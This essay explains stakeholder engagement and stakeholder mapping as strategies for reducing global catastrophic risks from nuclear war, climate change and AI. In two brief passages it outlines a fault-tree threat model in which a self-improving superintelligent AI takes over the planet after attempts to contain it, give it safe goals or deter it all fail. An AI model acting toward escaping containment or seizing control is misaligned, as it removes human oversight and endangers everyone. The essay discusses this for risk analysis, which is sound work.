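# Stakeholder engagement as a strategy for reducing global catastrophic risk

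## What stakeholder engagement means in work on catastrophic risk

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously harm human civilisation worldwide. The usual examples are nuclear war, extreme climate change, engineered pandemics and dangerous artificial intelligence (AI). Stakeholders are the people who can influence a decision that affects such a risk, and the people whom the decision would affect. Stakeholder engagement is an exchange between stakeholders and the people who study the risk. It aims to inform stakeholders, learn from them, and change what they do about the risk.

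### Who controls the risk

Researchers broadly agree on what a global catastrophe is but disagree about how severe an event must be to count as one. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, collected thresholds ranging from ten million deaths to a tenth or a quarter of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed at most about 5.4% of the people then alive, so it meets only the lowest of these thresholds. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, call such numerical thresholds arbitrary and refer instead to significant harm to global human civilisation. This looser wording is precise enough for stakeholder engagement, since a diplomat can help make nuclear war less likely without knowing whether it would kill more than a tenth of humanity.

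Nuclear war depends on a fairly small group of heads of government, their military staffs, and the legislators who fund the weapons. Researchers can estimate how much smoke would rise from burning cities, how much sunlight it would block and how badly harvests would fail, but they have no say over how many warheads a state keeps or whether anyone launches them.

Extreme climate change has nearly the opposite structure. Baum and Barrett describe environmental risks as side effects of large numbers of small actions, many of them in energy and agriculture. The decisions therefore lie with energy ministers, power companies, farmers, car buyers and voters. Climate scientists have little control over these decisions beyond their own votes.

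Baum and Barrett use a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that must hold for a disaster to happen, to trace how an AI far more intelligent than people might take over the planet. Someone must start a system that goes on to improve itself, and attempts to contain it, give it safe goals, or deter it from pursuing unsafe ones must all fail. Analysts can map these conditions, but developers and the governments that could regulate them make the decisions that determine whether the conditions are met.

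Analysts have occasionally worked inside the organisation whose decisions they were assessing. Before the first nuclear test, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and worked out that it almost certainly would not. Most people who now study catastrophic risk are outsiders, and it is often unclear whom they should approach. Sundaram and Mani write that it is almost impossible to be certain who is responsible for these risks, because the catastrophes have not happened yet. Governments deal with each hazard separately, and even the relatively advanced rules on nuclear and biological weapons may not cover the most extreme scenarios.

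### Two definitions of a stakeholder

R. Edward Freeman, the management scholar who popularised the term in the 1980s, defined a stakeholder as anyone who can affect an organisation's goals or is affected as it pursues them. Work on AI ethics has adopted this broad definition. *AI Sustainability in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón et al., 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, includes people with power over a project, people whose interests or rights it may affect, and vulnerable people it reaches.

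Baum and Barrett, who founded the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in 2011, define a stakeholder more narrowly, as anyone who plays an important role in decisions about the risk. Their examples are elected officials, citizens, business leaders and technologists.

The two definitions overlap a good deal, but an analyst would identify different stakeholders depending on which one they used. For example, smoke from a nuclear war on another continent could ruin the harvest of a subsistence farmer in a country without nuclear weapons. The farmer is a stakeholder in nuclear policy under Freeman's definition, but not under the narrow one, because the farmer has no role in any decision about the weapons. Leslie and colleagues and GCRI both use the term "stakeholder engagement", but Leslie and colleagues concentrate their process on affected communities, while GCRI looks for people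 who can act.

There is a decent practical case for defining stakeholders narrowly, as the people who can influence a risk, rather than broadly, as everyone it could affect. Everyone alive has a stake in nuclear war, as do people not yet born, and nobody can consult them all. If the only aim is to lower the risk, time with a defence official is probably more useful than time with a farmer. But the narrow definition favours people who already have power, some of whom create the risk. The analysis then treats their preferences as facts to work around and leaves out the farmer's.

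### What comes back from the conversation

In February 2015, GCRI set out its approach in *What Are the Best Ways to Prevent Global Catastrophe?* (Baum, 2015), an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The article described a project to study all the global catastrophic risks together by estimating the risks, evaluating actions that might reduce them, and comparing those actions with what others were already doing. GCRI also talked with people in government, industry, academia, the media and the public, who, Baum wrote, "tell us whether our ideas make any sense to them."

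Nuclear war was the worked example. The institute published a study in 2013 on the probability of one kind of nuclear war, and in 2014 it developed ideas for surviving a nuclear winter, the cold and dark that smoke from burning cities could cause. It then took this work to the United Nations, the US national laboratories and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and used the reactions to plan further research. The article lists these venues and describes the method, but does not report any decision that changed as a result.

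Baum and Barrett later wrote that analysts should use stakeholders' reactions to learn what stakeholders could do, what they would prefer to do, and what stops them. If an institution cannot take some action, the analysts can drop that action. If it could but would rather not, persuading it will take money or staff time, which the analysts should add to the cost of the action when they compare it with others. Talking with stakeholders can therefore change what the analysts recommend as well as how they present it.

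The National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 US report on how to describe risks to the people who must decide about them, gives an example of stakeholder engagement from outside catastrophic risk. A broad-based working group discussed the clean-up of Hanford, a site in Washington State that had produced material for nuclear weapons. The group asked for different analyses of different areas, depending on whether anyone planned to farm there. Risk analysts working alone could easily have run the same calculation for the whole site.

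### Publicity, lobbying and market research

Publicity is one-way communication. Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, divides twenty years of attempts to talk to the public about hazards into a series of stages. Experts first think that they only have to get the numbers right. Then they think they only have to tell people the numbers, then explain them, then point out that people already accept similar risks, then show people that the risk is a good deal for them, then treat them nicely. The idea of making people partners comes near the end. Fischhoff admits that the history is speculative, but a research group that publishes a report, emails it to a few ministries and never discusses it with anyone is doing something similar to the early stages.

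Engagement includes some publicity, since people cannot respond to an analysis they have never heard of. Fischhoff similarly says that the later stages build on the earlier ones rather than replace them, so a partner still needs correct numbers.

Lobbying, which means pressing a decision-maker for a particular outcome, is harder to distinguish from engagement. A committee of the National Academies held in 1989 that risk communication succeeds when it raises people's understanding and leaves them satisfied that they know enough, whether or not they agree with the communicator. Engagement on catastrophic risk has a further aim, because the analysts want the risk to fall. GCRI's *Solutions & Strategy* page acknowledges that important decision-makers often do not share the institute's values, and proposes looking for solutions that work from their perspective. This leaves the means open to discussion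 while the goal stays fixed. An analyst might ask a senator which safeguards the Senate would accept, revise the proposal, and then ask for the senator's vote, moving from engagement to lobbying, possibly in a single conversation. A useful test of whether the analyst is engaging or only lobbying is whether anything the senator could have said would have changed the request.

Market researchers do listen to people, but they do so to sell an existing product, and they tend to miss what people would ask for if they knew the options. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation to the US housing department, described surveys in poor American neighbourhoods in which mothers asked for small playgrounds first. She explains that most of the women did not know what else was on offer and assumed that a small request had the best chance. They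 might have answered differently had they known that free prepaid health insurance was a possibility. A survey that asks officials to rank catastrophic risks could go wrong in the same way if the officials have never heard of the cheapest remedies.

### Degrees of participation

Leslie and colleagues distinguish four degrees of participation in a decision, adapted from a guide for local councillors: inform, consult, partner and empower. Most such scales resemble Arnstein's ladder, which has eight rungs. Arnstein does not count the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as participation. She classes the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

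| Degree | What stakeholders do | Nearest rungs on Arnstein's ladder | A possible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Hear about decisions and developments | Informing | A health ministry publishes its pandemic plan |
| Consult | Give views on topics that others have chosen | Consultation | A regulator invites comments on draft AI rules |
| Partner | Help to choose the topics and share in the decisions | Partnership | A city and its residents plan flood defences together |
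| Empower | Set the agenda and decide | Delegated power, citizen control | A parliament agrees in advance to adopt a climate plan that citizens write |

The four degrees unfortunately omit placation, which is common. In placation, a few outsiders sit on a board and may advise freely, but the organisers keep the right to decide. Arnstein put the vast majority of the programmes under Model Cities, a federal scheme for poor urban areas, at this level or lower.

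Arnstein wrote about officials who held power and residents who did not, so each step up the ladder meant that officials gave some power away. This fits a government that consults its citizens about climate policy, but it fits GCRI badly, because a think tank has no power to give a defence minister, who already holds it. When analysts approach the powerful, they are near the bottom of the ladder themselves. They hope for a partnership but are likely to receive only a seat on an advisory board. Arnstein warned that powerholders sometimes hire their critics for their skills and sometimes to keep them quiet, and here that warning applies to the analysts.

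### Three reasons to let people take part

In 1990, Daniel Fiorino, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave three arguments for public participation in decisions about environmental risk, and later writers have mostly kept them. Kiss (2014), in *Why Should the Public Participate in Environmental Decision-Making?*, summarises them. The substantive argument is that participation improves decisions because lay people notice problems and solutions that experts miss. The instrumental argument is that it makes decisions more legitimate and leads to better results. The normative argument is that rule by experts is incompatible with democracy, so people have a right to a say even if they add no knowledge and would have accepted the decision anyway.

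Arnstein gives a good example of the substantive argument. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents who shopped at expensive local stores needed consumer education classes. The residents replied that the storekeepers gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead of holding the classes.

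Some survey evidence supports the instrumental argument. Fiorino's earlier article, *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*, cites a study that asked residents of five Massachusetts towns what would make them accept a hazardous waste facility. Offers of compensation had almost no effect. The most effective proposal was to let local officials and citizens carry out regular safety inspections. Survey answers about a waste site are only weak evidence of how people would respond to, say, a high-security laboratory, but these answers suggest that control can matter more to people than payment.

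In *Rationales for public participation in environmental policy and governance*, Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues criticise advocates' usual practice of presenting the three arguments as a package, because each argument implies inviting different people. An organiser who wants better decisions invites people with missing knowledge. One who wants acceptance invites people who could block the plan or whose help it needs, and one who believes in a right to a say invites everyone with a stake. For a policy on nuclear alerts, the first might invite the officers who handle false alarms, the second the legislators who control the budget, and the third a cross-section of the public in several countries, including some without nuclear weapons.

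Wesselink and colleagues also interviewed 43 professionals in water management and nature conservation in eleven European countries. The main reasons for organising participation were instrumental ones and legal requirements, a motive Fiorino had not listed. The researchers expect that participation organised to satisfy the law will be a formality that nobody acts on.

Baum and Barrett argue that stakeholder engagement improves analysis and leads to action that people will actually take. They do not appeal to a right to participate, which is consistent with their narrow definition of a stakeholder. Yet the normative argument, that people have a right to participate in decisions about risks they face, should be strongest for risks that expose everybody. It is also harder to apply to global catastrophe than to a waste site, because much of the concern about global catastrophe is for future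 generations, who cannot participate.

### From contact to lower risk

Engagement reduces risk only if five steps all succeed. An analyst has to reach someone who matters to the decision. That person has to understand the relevant part of the analysis, become willing to act, and then act. Finally, the action has to lower the risk.

If each of the five links has a 0.8 probability of holding, given that the ones before it have held, the whole chain holds with probability 0.8⁵, or about one in three. Real links are unlikely to be equally strong, and the weakest usually deserves the most attention. Raising one link's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the chance of success, while raising another's from 0.8 to 0.9 improves it by only an eighth.

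Contact can fail even when many people take part. In a North Carolina water-planning programme that Fiorino describes, officials used seventeen methods of participation, from newsletters to workshops, yet over half of the participants represented organised interest groups. Understanding can fail when experts are honest about their uncertainty with an audience used to confidence. Fischhoff noticed this in the debate on climate change, where the estimates of the most and the least worried scientists overlapped considerably, but people sometimes argued as though any guess were as good as another.

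People who understand a catastrophic risk are often still unwilling to act on it. Some care much less about distant generations than the analysts do, and others have political or economic reasons to reject the findings. This limits the direct approach, which is to present the analysis to decision-makers as a reason to act. Two other approaches are meant to get around this problem. Mainstreaming ties the risk to an issue that people already care about, and the co-benefits approach promotes an action for its advantages unrelated to the risk. The co-benefits approach can work even if people don't understand the risk, as long as they take the action for some other reason.

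A willing official may still lack the authority, budget or votes to act. Listening helps most here, because the official usually knows which of these is missing and an outside analyst often does not. The analyst can then ask for something else or talk to whoever controls the budget.

The last link, from action to lower risk, is the easiest to forget. Treaties can achieve little. Sundaram and Mani cite a survey which found that international law covers several catastrophic hazards, but often without clear means of enforcement. An action can also lower one risk and raise another. Baum and Barrett give the example of deciding not to launch a superintelligent AI, which would avoid the danger from the AI itself but give up any help a safe one might have offered against other catastrophes.

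Organisations tend to measure the link that is easiest to count. In the programmes Arnstein studied, officials judged participation by how many people came to meetings, took brochures home or answered a questionnaire. A think tank that reports how many officials it has briefed is similarly counting contacts, even though the other four links could all be broken.

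## Deciding whom to engage

An analyst can brief forty officials without reaching anyone who influences the decision that matters. The usual precaution is a stakeholder map, which lists the decisions on which a risk depends and the people who make or influence each one. Managers have made such maps for decades, mostly to get their own plans adopted. *Stakeholder Identification and Analysis Techniques* (Bryson, 2004) reviews fifteen ways of analysing stakeholders and cites Paul Nutt's study of 400 strategic decisions. Half of them failed, meaning that organisations never carried them out, carried them out only partly or got poor results. Nutt largely blamed decision-makers who had ignored what stakeholders wanted and knew. His study is not evidence about catastrophic risk, but making a map takes little more than a few afternoons and some sticky labels, so the case for it does not have to be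 very strong.

### Working back from the catastrophe

Most of Bryson's methods begin with a group suggesting names. This is reasonable for a public agency, whose stakeholders tend to make themselves known. With a catastrophic risk, the first names suggested are likely to be famous people and people the analysts already know. A safer approach is to start with the catastrophe, list the events required for it to happen, and then look for the decision behind each event.

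Baum and Barrett's fault tree for an AI takeover already lists the events that could lead to one, so an analyst only has to add the people who influence each event. Whether a self-improving system is started depends on a developer's leaders and whoever supplies their money and computers. Containment depends on the engineers who could halt a training run and the managers who decide whether they may, and safe goals depend on the research staff. The tree also includes the condition that superintelligence is physically possible, but nobody decides that, so the analyst has no one to add there.

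*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) distinguishes 14 scenarios for nuclear war, and a separate stakeholder map for each would not be excessive. For a war to start by false alarm, something has to set off a warning, officers have to judge that the attack may be real, and a leader has to order a launch in response. In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off such a warning in Russia. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Whoever should have passed it on was therefore one of the people who mattered that day, and a brainstorm about nuclear war would not identify that person.

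Breaking the risk into components also makes the analysis easier. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), questions about one component, such as whether a command system's communications work as intended, can be easier to answer than questions about the whole risk. Analysts can find out who tests those communications even if they can't estimate the probability of nuclear war.

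The next step is to identify who makes each decision, who advises them and who can block them. Naming "the government" or a treaty is too vague. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) found no central body with the power to coordinate responses to global catastrophic risks. In its 2019 survey, the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff and carried out inspections, while the ban on biological weapons had a support unit of three people and no inspections. An analyst who wanted inspections of biological laboratories would need to persuade the member states rather than the support unit, because the states make that decision. Their attempt to negotiate an inspection system failed in the early 2000s.

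Bryson also describes the influence diagram, in which a group draws arrows between stakeholders to show who influences whom and who is most central. When a decision-maker is out of reach, the group can use the diagram to look for someone less prominent who influences them and may agree to meet.

The last step is to rank people by influence and openness together. Suppose a head of government could cut some risk by 10%, but a meeting has a one in 10,000 chance of persuading them. An official who writes alert procedures could cut it by 0.5%, but has a one in 50 chance of agreeing. The expected reduction is 0.001% from the head of government and 0.01% from the official, so the official is worth ten times as much of the analyst's time. Real figures would be guesses, but even rough guesses help analysts avoid ranking people by fame.

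Bryson suggests that a small group should draft the stakeholder map in private, then show it to a larger group and ask who is missing. How many people to involve is a matter of judgement. Bryson concedes that there are no firm rules or good empirical evidence about when participation becomes too much or too little.

### Two ranking tools and what they overlook

The most common ranking tool is the power and interest grid, which Bryson takes from the management scholars Colin Eden and Fran Ackermann. A group draws a two-by-two grid and places each stakeholder by their power over the issue and their interest in it. "Players" have plenty of both, "subjects" have an interest but little power, "context setters" have power but little interest, and the "crowd" has little of either. The group moves stakeholders between positions until everyone in it accepts the result.

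A finance minister who controls the money for vaccine stockpiles but has never thought about engineered pandemics is a context setter on the grid. *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* gives typical advice for each cell, including cultivating the players and monitoring the context setters in case they become a risk. Monitoring is sensible for a wind farm developer, who gains little by getting an indifferent minister interested, but it is close to the opposite of what catastrophic risk requires. The minister may be indifferent only because nobody has explained the problem, in which case one good conversation could be worth more than a year with the players, who already know about it.

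According to the same advice, there is "only little need" to consider the crowd. That group would include a subsistence farmer who has never heard of nuclear winter, however much they stand to lose from one.

*Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) uses three attributes to explain which stakeholders managers prioritize. Power is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. Legitimacy means that people generally regard the stakeholder's claim as proper. Urgency means that the claim is important to the stakeholder and cannot wait. The more of these attributes managers see in a stakeholder, the more attention they will give it, and a stakeholder with all three comes first.

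Adding legitimacy improves the model, since it gives the farmer a place that does not depend on power. Urgency causes trouble because the finance minister, who has power and legitimacy but is pressing no claim, ranks below any well-connected company with a deadline next week. Bryson paraphrases the three attributes as power, legitimacy and "attention-getting capacity", but a catastrophe that has a small chance of happening in any given year gets little attention until it is too late. Mitchell and colleagues also set out to explain whom managers notice, not whom they ought to notice, so anyone who uses the model to decide whom to engage will overlook the same stakeholders that managers do.

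Both tools become more useful if analysts split "interest" into how much a person has at stake and whether the person knows it. Someone with great influence and a lot at stake who knows nothing about the risk should go near the top of the list.

Not every stakeholder on the map should be engaged, however. Mitchell and colleagues call a stakeholder with power and urgency but no legitimacy "dangerous". A terrorist group looking for a pathogen fits that description, and its decisions certainly affect the risk, but nobody should brief it. It is better to approach those who can block the group, such as the companies that sell made-to-order DNA.

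### Maps for nuclear war, climate change and AI

The table lists two important decisions for each risk. A working map would have dozens, with names.

| Risk | Decision | Who holds it | Who advises | Who can block or slow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Whether to launch | Heads of government | Warning officers, military commanders | Almost nobody, in the minutes available |
| Nuclear war | Which weapons to keep, and how ready | Heads of government, defence ministries | Military planners, weapons laboratories | Legislators, allies that host weapons |
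| Climate change | Which power stations to build or close | Energy ministries, power companies | Grid engineers, economists | Workers, local voters, courts |
| Climate change | How much coal, oil and gas to extract | Producers, many of them state-owned | Geologists, bankers | Investors, licensing authorities |
| AI | Whether to train and release a more capable model | Developers' leaders and boards | Research and safety staff | Chip and cloud suppliers, investors, regulators |
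| AI | Where to rely on AI | Armed forces, companies, individual users | Vendors, technical experts | Legislators, courts |

In the United States, the president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites Richard Nixon's boast that he could pick up the telephone and in twenty-five minutes seventy million people would be dead. The president therefore has the most influence on the map, but is also among the hardest people to reach. Military planners are more promising because they prepare the options from which a president would choose. Legislators control the money, and the US Senate must approve arms treaties by a two-thirds majority. Except for allies that host weapons, states without nuclear weapons have no part in either decision in the table, but they can organise their own treaties.

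Climate change involves a much wider range of stakeholders, and the table still leaves out many of them. Farming adds to the risk, so agriculture ministries and food companies need rows too. Workers have more power than one would expect from their wages, since a mine or power station may be the main employer in a district whose votes a government needs. The countries most exposed to climate change, such as low-lying island states, control almost none of the world's emissions. They have some formal power because the UN climate talks take decisions by consensus, which lets a determined minority hold out, though unfortunately oil exporters can do the same.

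In late 2026, the strongest publicly available AI models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download and run come from Chinese developers and are some months behind. A stakeholder map that covers only California would therefore miss people who can make a dangerous capability available to everyone, and a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it.

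Formal authority is also a poor guide to who has influence inside these companies. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days. The board had the formal authority to dismiss him, but an analyst who had mapped only the board would have left out the staff and Microsoft, whose pressure reversed the decision.

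Further up the supply chain, Nvidia designs most of the specialised AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, so a government that controls exports can slow developers it has no authority to regulate. The European Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2026. Armed forces are users with large budgets, and they can ask for systems that no consumer would want. Ordinary users have little influence individually, but they have somewhat more as voters.

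### People who cannot attend

During the Cuban missile crisis, John F. Kennedy reportedly told a friend that such decisions would be easy if it weren't for the people who had not yet lived. Baum and Barrett, who retell the story, doubt that the decisions would have been easy even without that concern. Still, Kennedy's concern gave future generations a kind of representation for a few days. It was precarious, because nobody could check how he weighed their interests or choose someone else to represent them.

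Mitchell and colleagues call stakeholders "dependent" if they have legitimate and urgent claims but no power. Their example is the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, whose victims, including the wildlife, needed the state government and the courts to act for them. Future people need a guardian even more, because they cannot bring their complaints to one.

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created a Future Generations Commissioner to protect the ability of future generations to meet their needs. The commissioner can advise public bodies, review how well they consider the long term, and make recommendations, but cannot veto decisions or fine anyone. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to achieve the same aim.

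Sophie Howe, the first Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, opposed a planned motorway around the city of Newport, and the Welsh first minister cancelled it in 2019, citing its cost and the damage to the environment. It is hard to say how much Howe's opposition contributed, since the cost alone might have been enough. The office has a more basic limitation for catastrophic risk because its remit is Welsh public bodies, while the British government makes the decisions about nuclear weapons.

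Stronger offices have not lasted. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations who could delay a bill by asking for time to study it, but it did not appoint a successor when the first term ended in 2006. Hungary set up an independent ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and merged the post into a general ombudsman's office in 2012. Two cases are weak evidence, but politicians have an obvious motive to remove an official who can delay their laws on behalf of people who do not vote.

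Living people without a say can at least find a government to speak for them. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, brought cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to pursue disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward. The other six states, including the most powerful, did not accept the court's authority, and the Marshall Islands had no way to make them take part. In 2016 the court declined to hear the remaining three cases, ruling that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them.

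Analysts can give one member of the planning group the job of arguing for people who are absent, such as future generations. This person may attribute their own opinions to people in the year 2200. Cremer and Kemp point out that most people could agree that extinction is bad, but would find it much harder to agree on which futures are good. The representative can therefore oppose nuclear war with reasonable confidence, but has much less basis for claiming that future people would want to settle other planets.

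### Who draws the map

So far, the analysts have decided which catastrophes to study and whom to talk to about them. Cremer and Kemp object to this. They use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. By that definition, they argue, the study of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) is decidedly elitist. Most of it takes place in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few very rich donors pay for much of it. By their count, the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI by December 2021.

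They also argue that few people share the field's founding outlook, which they call techno-utopian. It combines the hope that technology will carry people beyond human limits with the beliefs that the best future contains the most total well-being and that effects on the far future matter most. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, similarly write that a group of people with such hopes brought the field together around the turn of the century because they feared that AI could ruin those hopes. They add that research still concentrates, arguably too much, on technologies that many in the field want to see developed.

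Cremer and Kemp think this affects the advice governments receive. Their example is the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which ranked AI as the largest existential risk. It recommended research into making advanced AI safe, rather than a halt to its development or a survey of what citizens wanted. A London think tank then repeated the recommendation in a report for British policymakers. Cremer and Kemp want a more varied field, and want proposals to go through citizens' assemblies and win wider public approval before anyone adopts them.

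The usual reply is that some risks are urgent and only a few people can act on them, so analysts should spend their time getting access to those few. For example, there is no time to convene an assembly between a missile's launch and its impact.

This is true of the launch decision and of very little else on the three maps. Legislatures take years over weapons budgets, and ministries take years over power stations. Even the president's sole authority to launch was once an ordinary choice about procedure, and Cremer and Kemp cite it as a case in which fear of a catastrophe was used to justify taking power away from everyone else. Using urgency as a reason to talk only to the powerful can also lead to using it as a reason to give them more power. Access to leaders does not always bypass the public, either. Mikhail Gorbachev said that research on nuclear winter influenced him to reduce the nuclear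 danger, but Baum and Barrett add that the research owed much of its prominence to Carl Sagan, then at the height of his fame as a popular astronomer.

The objection has weak points too. Cremer and Kemp rely on a result by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers beats a group of individually better ones. Their model assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a good solution. That suits a search for ways to prevent false alarms, but the result does not settle this dispute, which is largely about which futures are worth wanting. Cremer and Kemp also complained that the field put AI, a speculative danger, ahead of climate change, for which there was far more evidence. AI has since advanced so fast that focusing on it early looks wise, and a field that mirrored public opinion in 2010 would probably not have done so. Rich donors' money has also not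 always produced the advice that Cremer and Kemp expected. The Future of Life Institute, which started with $10 million from Elon Musk, organised an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

Money may still affect what people are willing to say. The forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021) reported that senior scholars had tried to stop the paper it discusses for fear of offending donors. ("EA" is effective altruism, the movement that provides much of the field's money.) Several people who made funding decisions replied in public that they would not hold the criticism against anyone, and one offered to pay for more of it. Cremer did not know whether the fears were justified. But scholars who expect punishment will keep quiet even if they are wrong, so reassurance from donors helps only if scholars believe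 it.

One commenter complained that the paper never mentions how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. This matters because an assembly of living people could democratically decide to leave a risk to their grandchildren. Representative membership would help the farmer somewhat, but people in 2200 would still need a guardian because it would not directly help them.

Some defenders of the field argue that people of every outlook do best when they can steer the issues they care about most, so people who worry about the far future may as well run the small field that studies it. This argument is reasonable for research, which people are free to ignore, but much less convincing when the researchers ask a government for a law that everyone must obey.

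The two positions conflict less if a map shows choosing a request and delivering it as separate steps. A few analysts with good contacts may well be the right people to take a proposal on alert procedures to a defence ministry, but others can help decide what it contains. There is usually time before the meeting to show a draft to a few governments without nuclear weapons, or to a citizens' assembly. Outsiders could also redo the first step by writing their own list of the events that lead to catastrophe. If a list by analysts in Lagos or Dhaka included different decisions, the original group would learn that its map was incomplete while it could still change whom to approach.

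## Using what stakeholders say to choose between risk-reduction measures

With a stakeholder map, analysts know whom to talk to. They still have to decide what to ask for, and they usually have more ideas than money. Baum and Barrett score each possible action by how far it lowers the probability of a global catastrophe for what it costs:

ECE(a) = ([Pgc(∗) − Pgc(a)] / C(a)) × X

ECE(a) is the expected cost-effectiveness of action a. Pgc(∗) is the probability of a global catastrophe without the action, Pgc(a) is the probability with it, C(a) is the cost of the action, and X is the severity of the catastrophe.

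The loss X is the same for every action, so it cancels when analysts compare two actions. This is convenient because Baum and Barrett think it could be astronomically large or even infinite. They concede that infinity divided by infinity is not obviously one, and that using a single X treats all global catastrophes as equally severe. The second problem probably matters more in practice, since preventing a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity gets the same score as preventing extinction.

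Suppose the yearly probability of catastrophe is 0.50%. One action costs $2 million and lowers it to 0.49%, while another costs $10 million and lowers it to 0.47%. The first lowers the probability by 0.005 percentage points per million dollars and the second by 0.003, so the first is more cost-effective even though its total reduction is smaller.

### Packing the knapsack

Choosing the actions with the highest ratio of value to cost does not always give the best result, because budgets are limited and some actions, such as a treaty, cannot be carried out in part. Suppose the budget is 10. One action costs 6 and is worth 7, and two others cost 5 each and are worth 5 each. The first has the highest ratio, but buying it leaves 4, which is too little for either of the others. The other two fit the budget and are worth 10 together. Baum and Barrett therefore treat the choice as a knapsack problem,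 which involves finding the most valuable set of items that will fit in a bag.

Stakeholders can correct almost every number in this calculation. They can tell analysts which actions are impossible and which are unwelcome and therefore more costly. Officials may also reveal that they are already doing what the analysts want to propose, in which case Pgc(∗) already includes the benefit and the proposal adds little.

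*Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, describes how researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gathered this sort of information before making recommendations about the treaty that bans biological weapons. They worked with an expert on the treaty's procedures to learn what they could realistically achieve, then talked to the people involved and held a workshop with them before writing the report. Without this information, an inspection system for biological laboratories might score very well in the formula, because the people scoring it might not know that the last attempt to negotiate one failed.

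### What an interview is worth

An invented example shows when stakeholder interviews are worth their cost. An analyst has a budget of 10 and three possible actions, whose benefits add up. Action A costs 5 and is worth 6 if a ministry can adopt it, and nothing otherwise. B costs 4 and is worth 3. C costs 5 and is worth 2. Interviews at the ministry cost 1 and reveal whether it can adopt A. In this first version of the example, the interviews are always accurate.

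Suppose there is a 50% chance that A is impossible. Without interviews, the best choice is A and B, which together cost 9. B is worth 3 for certain and A is worth 3 on average, for a total of 6. If the analyst pays for interviews, 9 remains to spend. The analyst then buys A and B if A turns out to be possible, for a value of 9, and B and C if not, for a value of 5. The average value is 7, which is 1 more than without interviews.

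Let q be the chance that A is impossible. The informed choice is worth 9(1 − q) + 5q, or 9 − 4q. Without interviews, A and B are worth 9 − 6q on average, while B and C are always worth 5, and the analyst takes whichever option is worth more. The gain from interviews is therefore (9 − 4q) minus the larger of (9 − 6q) and 5.

| Chance that A is impossible (q) | Best choice without interviews | Value without interviews | Value with interviews | Gain |
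|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A and B | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 1/4 | A and B | 7.5 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | A and B | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 2/3 | Either pair | 5 | 6.33 | 1.33 |
| 3/4 | B and C | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | B and C | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The gain is zero at both ends because the analyst already knows the answer. When q is below two-thirds, the analyst would choose A without interviews, so interviewing helps by preventing a wasted purchase when A is impossible. Above two-thirds, the analyst would give up on A unless the interviews showed that it was possible. Interviews are most useful at two-thirds, where the analyst would otherwise be indifferent between the two pairs. This suggests interviewing people about proposals near the threshold between being adopted and dropped, and spending less time on favourites that the analyst would keep after almost any answer.

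The interviews here also use only money that would otherwise go unspent, because buying A and B leaves 1, which could not buy anything else on the list. If the interviews cost 2, the remaining 8 would not pay for either pair, and the analyst would do better to guess than to interview anyone, whatever the value of q.

Officials' reluctance to adopt a measure can reduce a plan's value nearly as much as their being unable to adopt it. Suppose the officials say that they could adopt A, but that winning over their colleagues would take another 2 in staff time. A now costs 7, and A and B together cost 11. With 9 left after the interviews, the analyst can do no better than fund A alone, which is worth 6, so a fairly modest extra cost has reduced the plan's value by a third.

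### What sixteen policymakers said

Published interviews with policymakers usually cover more than one action at one ministry. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology. They asked about the dangers of new technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well existing governance dealt with them, and what obstacles there were to improving it. Some interviewees were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies and civil society groups. Not all of them dealt directly with catastrophic threats.

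The researchers first recruited interviewees through trusted contacts and by approaching relevant organisations directly, then asked participants to suggest others (snowballing). They held the interviews from late 2019 through 2020, so the Covid-19 pandemic began partway through. Each interview lasted 30 to 80 minutes. The researchers then coded the transcripts and grouped the findings into four themes.

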